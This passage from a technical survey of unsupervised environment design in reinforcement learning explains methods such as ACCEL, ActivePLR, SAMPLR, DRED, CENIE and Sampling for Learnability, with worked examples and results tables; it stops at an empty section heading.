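The new measure allowed much less restricted terrain. In Enhanced POET, a small neural network takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so the landscapes can become steadily more intricate. The researchers measured progress by counting the new terrains that were neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers trained so far and that the system later solved. This count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET, as the possible obstacles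 ran out, but was still rising in Enhanced POET at 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

The researchers chose 15 terrains from early, middle and late stages of five runs, then trained ES and PPO directly on each one with the same computation that POET had used. Both solved some of the early terrains but none of the late ones. Gradually raising the landscape from flat to full height also did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late terrains.

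### ACCEL's replay loop with edits

ACCEL stands for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, use estimated regret as the fitness function. POET's range of 50 to 300 makes sense only for this walker's scoring system, whereas regret has the same meaning in any simulator. The algorithm keeps Robust PLR's loop, with a replay rate of 0.8 for mazes and 0.9 for the walker, but the buffer starts out with simple levels, such as empty rooms. Each replay also leads to an edit:

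1. The student trains on the stored level as usual.
2. The algorithm edits that level at random. In a maze, an edit makes five changes, which can add or remove blocks or move the goal.
3. The student plays the edited level without updating the policy, and the algorithm stores the level if its score is high enough.

The score is positive value loss, as in Robust PLR. The student trains on an edited level only after the level has scored high enough to enter the buffer and the algorithm replays it. The edits can be any kind of mutation, and some later methods use language models to make them.

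ACCEL also inherits Robust PLR's minimax-regret guarantee, which likewise applies only if training reaches an equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) also points out this limitation.

### One maze over several edits

In a simplified maze where success earns 1 and failure earns 0, positive value loss averages about q(1 − q), where q is the student's success rate. Suppose the buffer is full and its weakest level scores 0.15. A single lineage might then develop like this:

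| Level | Change | Success rate when scored | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty room | 80% | 0.16 | Already stored |
| B | A with a few blocks in the way | 60% | 0.24 | Stored |
| C | B with the blocks extended into a wall with one gap | 30% | 0.21 | Stored |
| D | C with the gap closed | 0% | 0 | Discarded |
| E | C with a dead end behind the gap, after more training | 50% | 0.25 | Stored |

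Level E would have been too hard for the student when it first encountered the empty room, and would have scored close to 0. By the time E appears, the student has practised on B and C. The student's success rate in the empty room may have risen to 99%, which lowers that room's score to 0.01, so a higher-scoring level can replace it.

Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze for 63 generations and tested four versions of the student on it, saved after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 policy updates. All four could solve the maze as it was at generation 27, though the earliest had the most left to learn from it. At generation 63, only the two latest versions achieved a high return.

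Editing a maze can also change how the student must behave. In three descendants of one maze, the student starts with much the same view. But in the first it can reach the goal by going up or left, in the second the goal is on the left, and in the third a wall blocks the path to the left. A student that has memorised one route will fail in at least one maze.

### When a small edit changes the regret completely

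ACCEL relies on regret varying smoothly with the environment parameters, so that levels a few edits away from a high-regret level tend to have high regret too. Closing the last gap in level C is an exception, because the maze becomes impossible and regret falls to zero. This does little harm, since the algorithm discards the edited level.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* shows that a locked door causes a more serious problem. In a maze with a key, a locked door and an open route to the goal, the student ignores the door and succeeds, so its regret is close to zero. If one more block closes the open route, the student has to fetch the key and unlock the door. A student that has never learned to do this fails every time, and its regret jumps to almost the full return.

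ACCEL can miss this level for two reasons. The maze before the edit is easy, so it scores low and is unlikely to stay in the buffer for editing. If the edit does occur, the student does worse on the edited maze than its value function predicted, so positive value loss is about 0 and ACCEL discards the maze even though its true regret is high.

### Mazes up to 101 cells wide

In the main maze experiment, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained five students per method for 20,000 policy updates, or about 350 million simulator steps for ACCEL and Robust PLR. The PAIRED results come from earlier experiments with about 30,000 updates. The table shows success rates on unseen mazes:

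| Method | Average of 12 test mazes | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 39% | 45% | 2% |
| Random levels | 62% | 45% | 43% |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 55% | 54% |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 88% | 97% | 52% |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 90% | 86% | 72% |

The researchers mainly report the interquartile mean, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the results. By that measure, ACCEL solves nearly everything and Robust PLR less than 80%. ACCEL's plain average of 90% is more informative about reliability because it includes the runs that failed. As in earlier work, the researchers used three of the test mazes to choose their settings.

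They also tested the students on mazes of 51 × 51 cells, although the training mazes were only 15 × 15 including the outer walls. ACCEL solved 53% of these and Robust PLR 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful students roughly followed the left-hand wall. At 101 × 101 cells, ACCEL's success rate dropped to 8%, compared with 4% each for Robust PLR and training on random levels.

Most of the gain appears to come from editing. In shorter runs, replacing the edits with an equal number of extra random levels lowered the average success rate from 79% to 58%. Training a network to choose the edits gave 74%, no better than choosing them at random.

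Evolution can also make the buffer too uniform if most of its levels descend from a few ancestors. In a small grid with lava, the researchers compared a buffer of 4,000 levels that received no newly generated levels with a buffer of 10,000 that received them 10% of the time. In the smaller buffer, more of the high-regret levels descended from just ten ancestors, and the student trained on it did worse in tests.

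ACCEL has scored lower in mazes elsewhere, including in the two comparisons by Mediratta and colleagues described earlier.

### ACCEL on POET's walking courses

Parker-Holder and colleagues also trained walkers on terrain like POET's, where all eight parameters could vary. They ran each method ten times. The table shows returns after 30,000 policy updates. A mean return of 300 counts as solving the Hardcore course.

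| Method | Average of six test courses | Hardcore course |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | −3 | −47 |
| Random levels | 61 | 24 |
| Robust PLR | 103 | 83 |
| ACCEL, starting from the full range | 141 | 163 |
| ACCEL, starting from easy terrain | 203 | 236 |

An identical student trained only on the Hardcore course for a billion steps scored 239 there, about the same as the best ACCEL students, which had trained on a much wider range of terrain. Starting with easy terrain accounts for about 60 of the 100 points by which ACCEL beat Robust PLR on average, but in the mazes the choice of starting levels hardly mattered. Random terrain in this simulator is often too hard to learn from, and students trained on it may learn only to avoid falling.

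To compare ACCEL more closely with POET, the researchers removed the stairs, as in POET's main experiments, and trained for 50,000 updates. A growing share of the terrains in ACCEL's buffer were extremely challenging by POET's thresholds, even though ACCEL used no bonus for novelty. On newly generated, extremely challenging terrains, ACCEL's students succeeded 12% of the time and Robust PLR's students 1%.

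ACCEL ran on a single graphics processor and needed far less simulation than POET to create such terrains, but its paper gives two figures for the difference. Parker-Holder and colleagues put ACCEL's total at less than 0.05% of POET's environment steps in their introduction and at less than 0.5% in their results, where ACCEL uses 2.07 billion steps. The larger figure fits POET's settings better. Training 20 walkers for 25,200 iterations, with 512 episodes of up to 2,000 steps per walker in each iteration, takes at most about 516 billion steps, and 2.07 billion is 0.4% of that. Counting POET's transfer tests would lower the share somewhat, but for a share of 0.05% POET would have needed more than 4 trillion steps.

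### Many specialists or one generalist

POET ends with a population of walkers, each trained for one terrain with a fixed random seed, whereas ACCEL produces one student that has to handle every level in its buffer. The single student is more practical for a robot that will meet unfamiliar ground, because nobody has to work out which of 20 walkers suits the ground ahead.

Specialists can probably solve harder terrains than generalists. When Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL on six extremely challenging terrains from POET's runs, its average success rate was 12% on one and between 0% and 3% on the other five. Nine of the ten students solved at least one terrain at least once in 100 attempts. The test was harder than POET's own task because ACCEL's students faced a new random version of the terrain on each attempt, while POET's walkers had each solved only one version. Nobody knows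 whether any of POET's walkers could have solved two of the six terrains.

A single student also doesn't need POET's transfer step, because whatever it learns on one level is available on all the others. But it can't keep two incompatible ways of walking unless it can recognise from its observations which one the terrain requires.

### Results since 2025

Gilewicz and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, training five four-legged robots with 14 methods. For each robot and test set, they put a method in the top group if no other method was significantly better. ACCEL was in 11 of the 20 top groups, more than any other method except a hand-designed terrain curriculum, which was in 13. That curriculum raises the difficulty when at least half of the robots on a terrain succeed and lowers it when they cover too little ground. It uses neither a level buffer nor a regret estimate.

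The table compares ACCEL with this curriculum and with random sampling from easy terrain, which is also where ACCEL starts. It gives success rates on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no method had trained on:

| Robot | Random terrain: ACCEL | Easy terrain only | Hand-designed | Structured terrain: ACCEL | Easy terrain only | Hand-designed |
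|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 90.5% | 90.2% | 87.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% | 58.9% |
| Go1 | 53.7% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 45.1% | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Go2 | 27.8% | 33.2% | 34.1% | 33.4% | 23.8% | 27.7% |
| Barkour | 54.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 38.3% | 28.3% | 42.8% |
| Spot | 17.4% | 14.1% | 16.5% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 11.9% |

On random terrain, the easy start alone does about as well as ACCEL or better on every robot except Spot. On structured terrain, ACCEL beats it by 2 to 10 points on all five robots, so replay and editing seem to help with unfamiliar conditions. The hand-designed curriculum does slightly better than ACCEL on structured terrain for three robots and worse for two.

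ACCEL has done worse where its smoothness assumption fails. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* tested it on mazes with a key and a locked door, after training on grids of 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 cells. The learned teacher DEGen did substantially better, even when ACCEL used a new regret estimate that had improved its results in ordinary mazes. According to *PACE*, PLR and ACCEL perform strongly, but the scores they use to choose levels remain imperfect.

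ATLAS, a method from *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), generates the task along with the level and can edit both. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers disabled either kind of edit.

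## Training a building controller for extreme weather by seeking uncertainty

ACCEL, PLR and PAIRED do not account for how often each level will occur once the agent is in use. This is a drawback for a building's heating and cooling system, which should work best in its usual weather and still cope with a rare heatwave. Jang and colleagues designed ActivePLR for this situation. It keeps PLR's buffer but replaces the random generator with a search for weather in which the agent's value estimate is most uncertain. In their experiments, domain randomisation and Robust PLR both performed worse in normal weather than ordinary training did, which raises the question of how far a curriculum can move away from the conditions the agent will meet.

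### Five settings for the weather

The simulator, Sinergym, models a single-storey building of 464 square metres. Every hour, the agent sets one target temperature for the heating and one for the cooling. It observes 20 numbers, including the outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine. An episode lasts a year, or 8,760 steps. The reward for each hour is

R = −0.5 · 0.0001 · P − 0.5 · 0.1 · D

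where P is the electric power in watts and D is the predicted percentage of people who feel uncomfortable. D counts only if the building is occupied and D is above 20. Using 5,000 watts therefore costs 0.25. If 30% of the occupants are uncomfortable, that costs another 1.5, but 15% costs nothing.

Sinergym reads a year of hourly weather recordings from Arizona and adds random noise to each of five outdoor variables. The noise for each variable drifts around a fixed average, and these five averages are the environment parameters. Raising the first by 5 makes the whole year about 5 °C warmer, so each level represents a changed climate rather than a single storm.

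### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout* switches off random units in a neural network, normally only during training. *Monte Carlo dropout* also does this when the network makes predictions, so the same input gives a slightly different output each time. The variance of these outputs serves as a measure of the network's uncertainty. ActivePLR applies it to the *critic*, the network that estimates the value function. It runs the critic C = 10 times on the same state s, dropping each unit with probability 0.1, and computes

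u(s) = (1/C) Σ V_c(s)² − ((1/C) Σ V_c(s))²

Suppose four runs on a mild day give values of −10, −10.5, −9.5 and −10. The variance is 0.125. If four runs on a humid, very hot day give −10, −12, −9 and −13, the variance is 2.5. The critic has probably had less training on weather like the second day, so ActivePLR would prefer it. Jang and colleagues chose dropout because it takes less computation than training several separate networks.

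This score doesn't estimate regret, because the critic's prediction of the agent's return in a heatwave may be uncertain even if the agent already handles the heatwave as well as any policy could.

### From uncertainty to new weather

The five weather variables are inputs to the critic, so the algorithm can calculate how the uncertainty would change if the air were slightly warmer or the wind slightly stronger. It then moves the weather in the direction that raises the uncertainty:

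θ ← θ + η · ∇_θ u([θ, s̄])

Here s̄ is the rest of the initial state and η is the step size. The search takes 91 steps. The gradient passes only through the critic, so the search doesn't need to run the simulator, whereas PLR has to run the agent on a level before scoring it. The method only works if the agent can observe the environment parameters and at least some of them are continuous, unlike the positions of walls in a maze.

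The score depends on the first state of the year, and the agent's discount factor is only 0.8. A reward 24 hours ahead has a weight of 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%, so the score mostly reflects uncertainty about the first day, although the new weather lasts all year.

One round of ActivePLR goes as follows:

1. The algorithm decides at random whether to replay a stored climate. The chance of replay rises as the buffer fills.
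2. If it doesn't replay one, it searches for a new climate by gradient ascent.
3. The agent controls the building for a simulated year and learns from it with PPO, whether the climate is new or replayed.
4. The algorithm stores the climate with its value loss, which determines how often it comes up again.

Jang and colleagues also tried Robust PLR's rule of not training on new levels, but it worked less well here. A simpler variant, *ActiveRL*, has no buffer and searches for a new climate every time.

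### Keeping the weather realistic

Left alone, the search could find weather that confuses the critic because it is impossible. ActivePLR limits it in two ways.

The *hard constraints* are a lower and an upper limit for each variable, such as −31 °C and 61 °C for temperature or 0 and 23 metres per second for wind speed. The search adds a penalty for crossing a limit and increases the penalty's weight while the weather stays outside that limit. Simple gradient steps could oscillate because the search adjusts the weather and the penalty weights toward opposing goals, so the algorithm uses the *extragradient* method. This method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there and applies it from the original point.

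The *soft constraint* subtracts a term for the distance from normal weather θ₀, so the search maximises

u([θ, s̄]) − κ · ‖θ − θ₀‖

With κ = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, a climate at distance 2 with a variance of 3 scores 2, while a stranger one at distance 6 with a variance of 4 scores 1.

When Jang and colleagues varied κ between 0 and 0.5 in ActiveRL, larger values tended to be better in both normal and extreme weather. They had expected a large κ to help in normal weather and hurt in extreme weather.

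### Results in six kinds of weather

The researchers tested each controller in normal Arizona weather and five extreme versions: a hot drought, a wet and windy storm, a humid heatwave, a cold snap and erratic weather. Each learning method had five trials of 3 million steps. The simplest comparison, plain training, used PPO in normal weather only. The researchers also tested a controller with hand-written rules, which used different target temperatures in summer and winter and switched the system off when the building was empty.

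In normal weather, ActivePLR earned a reward 9% better than plain training and 24% better than the hand-written rules. Over all six conditions, it was 3% better than plain training, so its average gain in the extreme conditions must have been below 3%, which is modest for a method aimed at extreme weather. ActivePLR did significantly better than every earlier method in the drought, the storm and the cold snap, and was competitive in the other two extreme conditions. It also had 15% fewer days with too much discomfort than plain training.

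The extreme conditions were hand-made and possibly unrealistic, so Jang and colleagues also tested on 120 weather records from across the United States. ActiveRL beat every baseline on all 120, with a median improvement of 5% over plain training. It did about as well as ActivePLR in most tests, so ActivePLR's buffer seems to add little there.

The buffer may matter more when the simulator changes. To imitate the move to a real building, the researchers ran the same simulator in 15-minute steps instead of hourly ones. The reward fell by 8.5% for plain training, about 7% for domain randomisation and Robust PLR, 6.1% for ActiveRL and 3.1% for ActivePLR. This is encouraging, but a finer time step is a much smaller change than moving to a real building, where sensors can be faulty and windows may be open.

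### Why random weather did worse than normal weather

Domain randomisation and Robust PLR beat the hand-written rules by 9% in normal weather, but plain training was another 8% better. In the extreme conditions, domain randomisation only matched the rules, while Robust PLR beat them but still did worse than plain training. Domain randomisation and Robust PLR also did poorly on the 120 real weather records.

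Jang and colleagues think the random weather was too unrealistic to teach anything useful. This is plausible because a temperature drawn uniformly between −31 °C and 61 °C is below −10 °C or above 40 °C about 45% of the time. Since each setting shifts a whole year, many draws describe climates found nowhere on Earth. Robust PLR can choose only among climates from this same generator.

The set-up may also have limited both methods. Training lasted three million steps, or about 340 simulated years, which gave far fewer episodes than the maze experiments. With Jang and colleagues' PLR settings, replay becomes certain once the buffer holds ten climates, whereas the original Robust PLR buffer could hold 4,000 mazes.

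None of the baselines drew random weather from a narrow range around normal, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of seeking uncertainty from the benefit of staying close to realistic conditions. The results for κ suggest that staying close matters a lot, much as restricting random sampling to easy terrain helped Gilewicz and colleagues' robots.

### When a curriculum changes the odds

Unrealistic levels waste training time, but a curriculum can also mislead the agent when every level is realistic. This happens when the teacher trains the agent on a different distribution of levels from the one it will meet in use. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this mismatch *curriculum-induced covariate shift* in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

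In one test, the student crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. The right fruit is fixed for each level but hidden from the student. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. If the apple is correct in 70% of levels in use, always choosing it earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the teacher makes the apple correct in 90% of the training levels, the apple earns 2.7 on average in training and the banana earns 1, so the student learns to choose the apple even though the banana earns more in use.

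The shift does no harm if the student can tell which level it is in. Let τ be everything the student has observed and done so far, and let P̄ be the true distribution of levels. The value of a policy π is then

V̄(π | τ) = Σ_θ P̄(θ | τ) · V(π | τ, θ)

If τ identifies the level, P̄(θ | τ) is 1 for that level and 0 for all others, however often the teacher selects it. The teacher's distribution must still include every level the student will face in deployment. Problems arise with *aleatoric* parameters, which the student can't determine from its observations before it has to act.

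The simplest remedy, *naive grounding*, draws the hidden parameters from their true distribution and lets the teacher choose only the rest. In the fruit test, the teacher still controlled the number of rooms, and the student learned to choose the banana and to cross more rooms. Domain randomisation levelled off at a return of about 1, and Robust PLR did worst because its teacher kept changing which fruit was correct.

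### SAMPLR's second simulator

Naive grounding is less suitable for a car that must handle rare, invisible black ice. The student gets little practice on icy roads if the teacher can't choose them, but if the teacher can, the student may learn to drive too slowly, as if every road were icy.

*Sample-Matched PLR* (SAMPLR) lets the teacher choose the ice but corrects what the student learns from it. At each step of a replayed level:

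1. The algorithm works out the distribution of the hidden parameters, given the true odds and what the student has experienced so far.
2. It resets a second simulator to the current state and redraws the hidden parameters from that distribution.
3. It carries out the student's action in the second simulator, and PPO learns from the resulting reward and next state.
4. The first simulator carries on with the level the teacher chose.

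In Jiang and colleagues' driving experiment, each tile of road is icy with probability q. The true distribution of q is Beta(1, 15), which has a mean of 1/16, or about 6%. Suppose the teacher picks a track with 60% ice, and 12 of the first 20 tiles turn out to be icy. The updated distribution is Beta(13, 23), with a mean of 36%. The student still drives on a very icy track, but it learns from outcomes that match what a well-informed driver would expect there.

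The accompanying theorem covers a student whose policy is within ε of the best possible on the highest-regret levels. Regret is no higher on any other level, so the policy is within ε of the best on every level, including very rare ones. "Best" means best given the true odds, in the situations that arise on a given level. As with Robust PLR, the guarantee assumes that the teacher finds the highest-regret levels.

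Jiang and colleagues trained ten students per method and tested them on Formula One tracks. The table shows average returns:

| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

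SAMPLR matched naive grounding under the true distribution and performed significantly better than the other methods at 40% ice and above. Surprisingly, Robust PLR trained its students on less ice than the other methods did. Ice-free tracks allow higher returns, and therefore higher regret, so its teacher selected them more often.

SAMPLR needs to know the true distribution and needs a simulator that can quickly reset to any state. Sinergym takes about 3 seconds to reset to new weather. ActivePLR resets it once per simulated year, which adds up to about 17 minutes over a training run. SAMPLR would reset it at each of the 3 million steps, which would take 104 days, whereas an ActivePLR trial took 12 hours. Jang and colleagues therefore left SAMPLR out of their comparison.

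It might not have helped much anyway, because the building's controller observes all five weather variables, so little about the level is hidden from it. The poor results there more likely came from training wasted on weather that never occurs than from wrong beliefs about the odds.

### DRED, which learns from example levels

Instead of correcting the student's experience, a teacher can try to generate only levels that resemble those the student will meet. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED* (data-regularised environment design), assume that the designer has a limited set of example levels from the intended task. Training on the examples alone invites memorisation. Under certain conditions, the generalisation gap is at most

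√(2D² · I / |L|)

where |L| is the number of training levels, D limits the size of the returns and I measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which level it is in. The bound falls if there are more levels or if the agent relies less on recognising them.

The second effect helps explain why PLR works. On Procgen games with 200 training levels, Garcin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the current level from the agent's internal representation. It was right 49% of the time after uniform sampling and 35% after PLR. A value function can predict each level's return perfectly only by recognising the level, so when PLR avoids levels with low value loss, it avoids those the agent has begun to memorise. Selecting levels directly for being hard to recognise cut the classifier's accuracy to 19% but gave the worst test scores, because an agent that does badly on all levels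 also has a small gap between training and test scores.

DRED generates more levels with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learns to compress a level into a short code and to rebuild a level from a code. It makes new levels by decoding points between the codes of two examples. The student plays these new levels without training on them, and DRED discards any that the student never solves. Early in training, the student practises almost entirely on the original examples, and the share of generated levels rises gradually.

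The test task resembles the cave example from Agents Lab, with moss near the goal and lava away from it. There were 512 example levels and five training runs per method. On 2,048 new levels of the same kind, DRED's returns were 1.2 times those of the next best method. On levels nine times larger, it solved three times as many. Domain randomisation, Robust PLR and ACCEL did poorly even on the 512 examples, because their levels did not reflect how moss and lava relate to the goal.

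DRED's success was only partly due to its autoencoder, since a version that used ACCEL's random edits instead still came second. That version did much worse when it mixed in edited levels freely from the start, so limiting unfamiliar levels early in training is important. DRED needs examples, which many tasks lack, but buildings are a promising case because weather stations supply plenty of records.

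### Diversity and novelty

Even when every level is realistic, choosing levels by regret can also fill the buffer with near-copies of one hard level. Once the student has practised on one, the rest teach it little. *Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) therefore introduces DIPLR, which favours levels that lead the student to behave differently.

DIPLR compares levels by the states and actions along the student's trajectories, using the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one set into another. If a student visits positions 0, 1 and 2 in one corridor and 1, 2 and 3 in another, moving every point by 1 turns the first set into the second, so the distance is 1. A level's diversity is its distance from the most similar level in the buffer. DIPLR adds this diversity to Robust PLR's regret estimate when it decides which levels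 to store and replay. It doesn't compare environment parameters directly, which would be simpler, because the same parameters can produce very different terrain when the simulator adds randomness.

Over ten runs in mazes, DIPLR beat Robust PLR by more than 20%, based on the middle half of the results. Choosing training environments by diversity alone did at least as well as Robust PLR in the mazes, and better in five of the six walking tests. Li and colleagues did not compare DIPLR with ACCEL.

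CENIE, from Teoh and colleagues, addresses two drawbacks of DIPLR. Comparing every pair of levels becomes expensive, since a buffer of 4,000 levels has about 8 million pairs. And a level can differ from everything in the buffer while repeating what the student practised an hour ago. CENIE instead fits a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the student's recent states and actions. A level's novelty is

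−(1/n) Σ log p(x_t)

where p(x_t) is the density of this mixture at the t-th of n state-action pairs in the new trajectory. If the density is 0.1 throughout, the novelty is 2.3, and if it is 0.001, the novelty is 6.9. CENIE then combines the replay probabilities for novelty and regret in a weighted average.

In mazes of 51 × 51 cells, adding CENIE raised Robust PLR's success rate from below 10% to nearly 50%, about the same as ACCEL's. Adding it to ACCEL made little difference in these large mazes but improved the results in all eight smaller ones and in five of six walking tests. The walkers also experienced a wider range of situations with CENIE. When Teoh and colleagues projected all states and actions onto a flat map, the share covered rose from 43% to 55% for Robust PLR and from 43% to 48% for ACCEL. Each method had only five runs.

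In car racing, selecting for novelty left the buffer's total estimated regret about the same or slightly higher. This may be partly because value estimates are less accurate in unfamiliar states, which can inflate the regret estimate.

Neither DIPLR nor CENIE checks whether a level could occur in practice. A year at 60 °C would probably count as both diverse and novel, so training a building controller with either method would still require constraints like ActivePLR's.

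### Active learning over an ordered set of levels

*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) introduces PATH, a method that selects levels by positive value loss, as Robust PLR does. The word "active" in the title does not refer to the agent's uncertainty. PATH adds an explicit ordering of levels, in which the designer specifies which changes make a level harder, such as adding one to five blocks to a maze. PATH first follows random paths from easy levels to harder ones, moving on only when the agent does well enough. It later concentrates on paths through levels with a high regret estimate.

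On walking courses, PATH reached about 90% of the normalised return and ACCEL less than 60%. On 1,000 random terrains, many probably too hard for any of the students, PATH solved 11% and ACCEL 4%. Following random paths throughout gave fast early progress that levelled off, while using the regret estimate from the start was slower at first but eventually did better. In mazes, PATH solved 98% of the hand-made tests, and ACCEL and PLR about 80%. PATH never left the random stage in the mazes, so its advantage there came from the ordering and the mastery rule rather than from active selection.

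## Sampling for Learnability, which trains on levels solved only sometimes

Robust PLR, ACCEL and PATH all choose levels by an estimate of regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these estimates on a robot navigation task and found that they were only weakly related to regret. The student spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered. The researchers proposed *Sampling for Learnability* (SFL), which measures the student's success rate directly and trains it on levels it solves about half the time. Similar rules now help choose problems for training language models to reason with reinforcement learning.

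### A test with 2,500 navigation levels

The test used JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot half a metre wide must drive to a goal on an 11 × 11 metre map without hitting the walls. The robot observes its own speed, the direction of the goal and the distances to obstacles within 6 metres, but not the map itself.

Rutherford and colleagues took the best student that PLR had trained with the MaxMC score and had it play random levels. From these they selected 2,500 levels, divided equally among ten success-rate bins, so that rarely solved levels were as common as easy ones. The student then played each selected level again in ten parallel copies, and the researchers compared its success rate p with each regret estimate.

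On a solvable level where only reaching the goal matters, regret is 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, so a good estimate of regret should fall as p rises. MaxMC instead had a slight positive correlation with p, and it was uncorrelated with p(1 − p), which is highest for levels solved half the time. Positive value loss was weakly correlated with p(1 − p), but it varied so much between levels that those the agent had mastered often got high scores too.

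The level buffers reflect this. The table gives averages over training, with p(1 − p) in the last column:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, positive value loss | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| All random levels sampled by SFL | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
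| Levels selected by SFL | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the PLR and ACCEL buffers were hardly better than a random sample. The comparison is approximate because each method trained its own student.

### How a poor value function misleads the estimates

Both estimates compare what the student achieved with what its value function predicted. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the predictions are poor because the robot sees so little of the map.

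Suppose two levels look identical from the start, with a wall between the robot and the goal. In level A the way round is wide, and the student always succeeds. In level B it is narrow, and the student succeeds half the time. Success earns 1 and failure 0. If the levels are equally common, the value function learns to predict 0.75 for both. Treating each episode as a single step gives these scores:

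| | Level A | Level B |
|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 0.5 |
| MaxMC | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Positive value loss | 0.25 | 0.125 |

MaxMC gives the two levels the same score, because the best result and the prediction are the same in both. Positive value loss even gives the mastered level a higher score, because each success exceeds the prediction by 0.25, failures add nothing, and the mastered level has more successes. If the value function distinguished the levels, it would predict 1 for level A and 0.5 for level B, and both estimates would then be 0 for A and positive for B.

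### Learnability

SFL does without the value function when it scores a level. The student plays the level, and the score is the *learnability* p(1 − p):

| Success rate p | Learnability | Regret, if solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A level that the student never solves has the highest possible regret if it is solvable, but its learnability is zero whether or not it is solvable. SFL therefore doesn't require knowing which levels are impossible.

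Rutherford and colleagues justify the formula in three ways. First, p is the chance that an episode gives the student a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much the student can still improve, so their product is a rough estimate of expected improvement. Second, the product is the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the student is. Third, *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar rule mathematically from the idea in educational psychology that people learn most from tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy.

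One of their derivations uses a task with a single decision between two actions. The good action reaches the goal with probability p*, and the bad one never does. A student that picks the good action with probability q therefore succeeds with probability p = q · p*. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, which here changes the policy only after a success because failures return 0. The policy has one weight per action. A success raises the weight of the good action by η(1 − q) and lowers the other by the same amount, where η is the learning rate. The expected movement towards the best policy is

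p · 2η(1 − q) = 2η · p(1 − p/p*)

If the best policy always succeeds, p* is 1 and this becomes 2η · p(1 − p), so the most learnable task gives the fastest progress. The derivation assumes that practice on one task doesn't help the student with the others, whereas researchers use UED in the hope that it will.

Tzannetos and colleagues select the task with the highest p(p* − p). SFL in effect sets p* to 1, which overrates levels where luck decides the outcome. If a level depends on a coin toss, p and p* are both 0.5, so the original rule scores it 0, while SFL gives it the maximum score of 0.25.

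### The algorithm and its default numbers

1. SFL generates 5,000 random levels. The student plays each one for 2,000 steps without updating its policy, which gives a success rate for every level.
2. The 1,000 levels with the highest learnability become the new buffer.
3. SFL assembles a batch of 256 levels, half of them drawn uniformly from the buffer and half newly generated.
4. The student plays the batch with its current policy, and PPO updates the policy.
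5. After 50 such updates, SFL returns to step 1.

SFL doesn't need PLR's staleness term because it replaces all the scores every 50 updates. The researchers adjusted the settings for each domain. In JaxNav, for example, the buffer held only 100 levels and supplied the whole batch.

One round of scoring in step 1 uses 10 million simulation steps, while the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million in JaxNav. Even so, a single-robot run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomisation and 84 for Robust PLR. Scoring is fast because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor and no gradients are needed.

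### Testing on the worst levels

UED researchers usually test their students on a small set of hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues object that the choice of mazes is arbitrary, and that such tests don't check UED's central claim, which is robustness on the worst levels that are still solvable. They propose a test based on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average result in the worst α% of cases:

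1. Draw 10,000 random levels in which the goal is reachable.
2. Let the trained student play each level ten times.
3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Let the student play these levels again, and report its average success in the new episodes only.

The replay in step 4 removes a bias. Suppose a student has a 90% chance of success on every level. After ten episodes on each of 10,000 levels, its worst 100 levels would show an average success rate of about 58% by chance. Replaying those 100 levels would give an average close to 90%.

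With α = 100, the result is the ordinary average. Using a small α comes close to testing minimax regret, because the solvable levels with the lowest success rates also have the highest regret.

Hand-made mazes are still useful for testing agents on structures such as labyrinths. The CVaR test barely covers these, because its 10,000 levels come from a random generator that almost never builds them. The test may also put ACCEL at a disadvantage, since ACCEL's edits move its training levels away from what the generator usually produces.

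### Results in four domains

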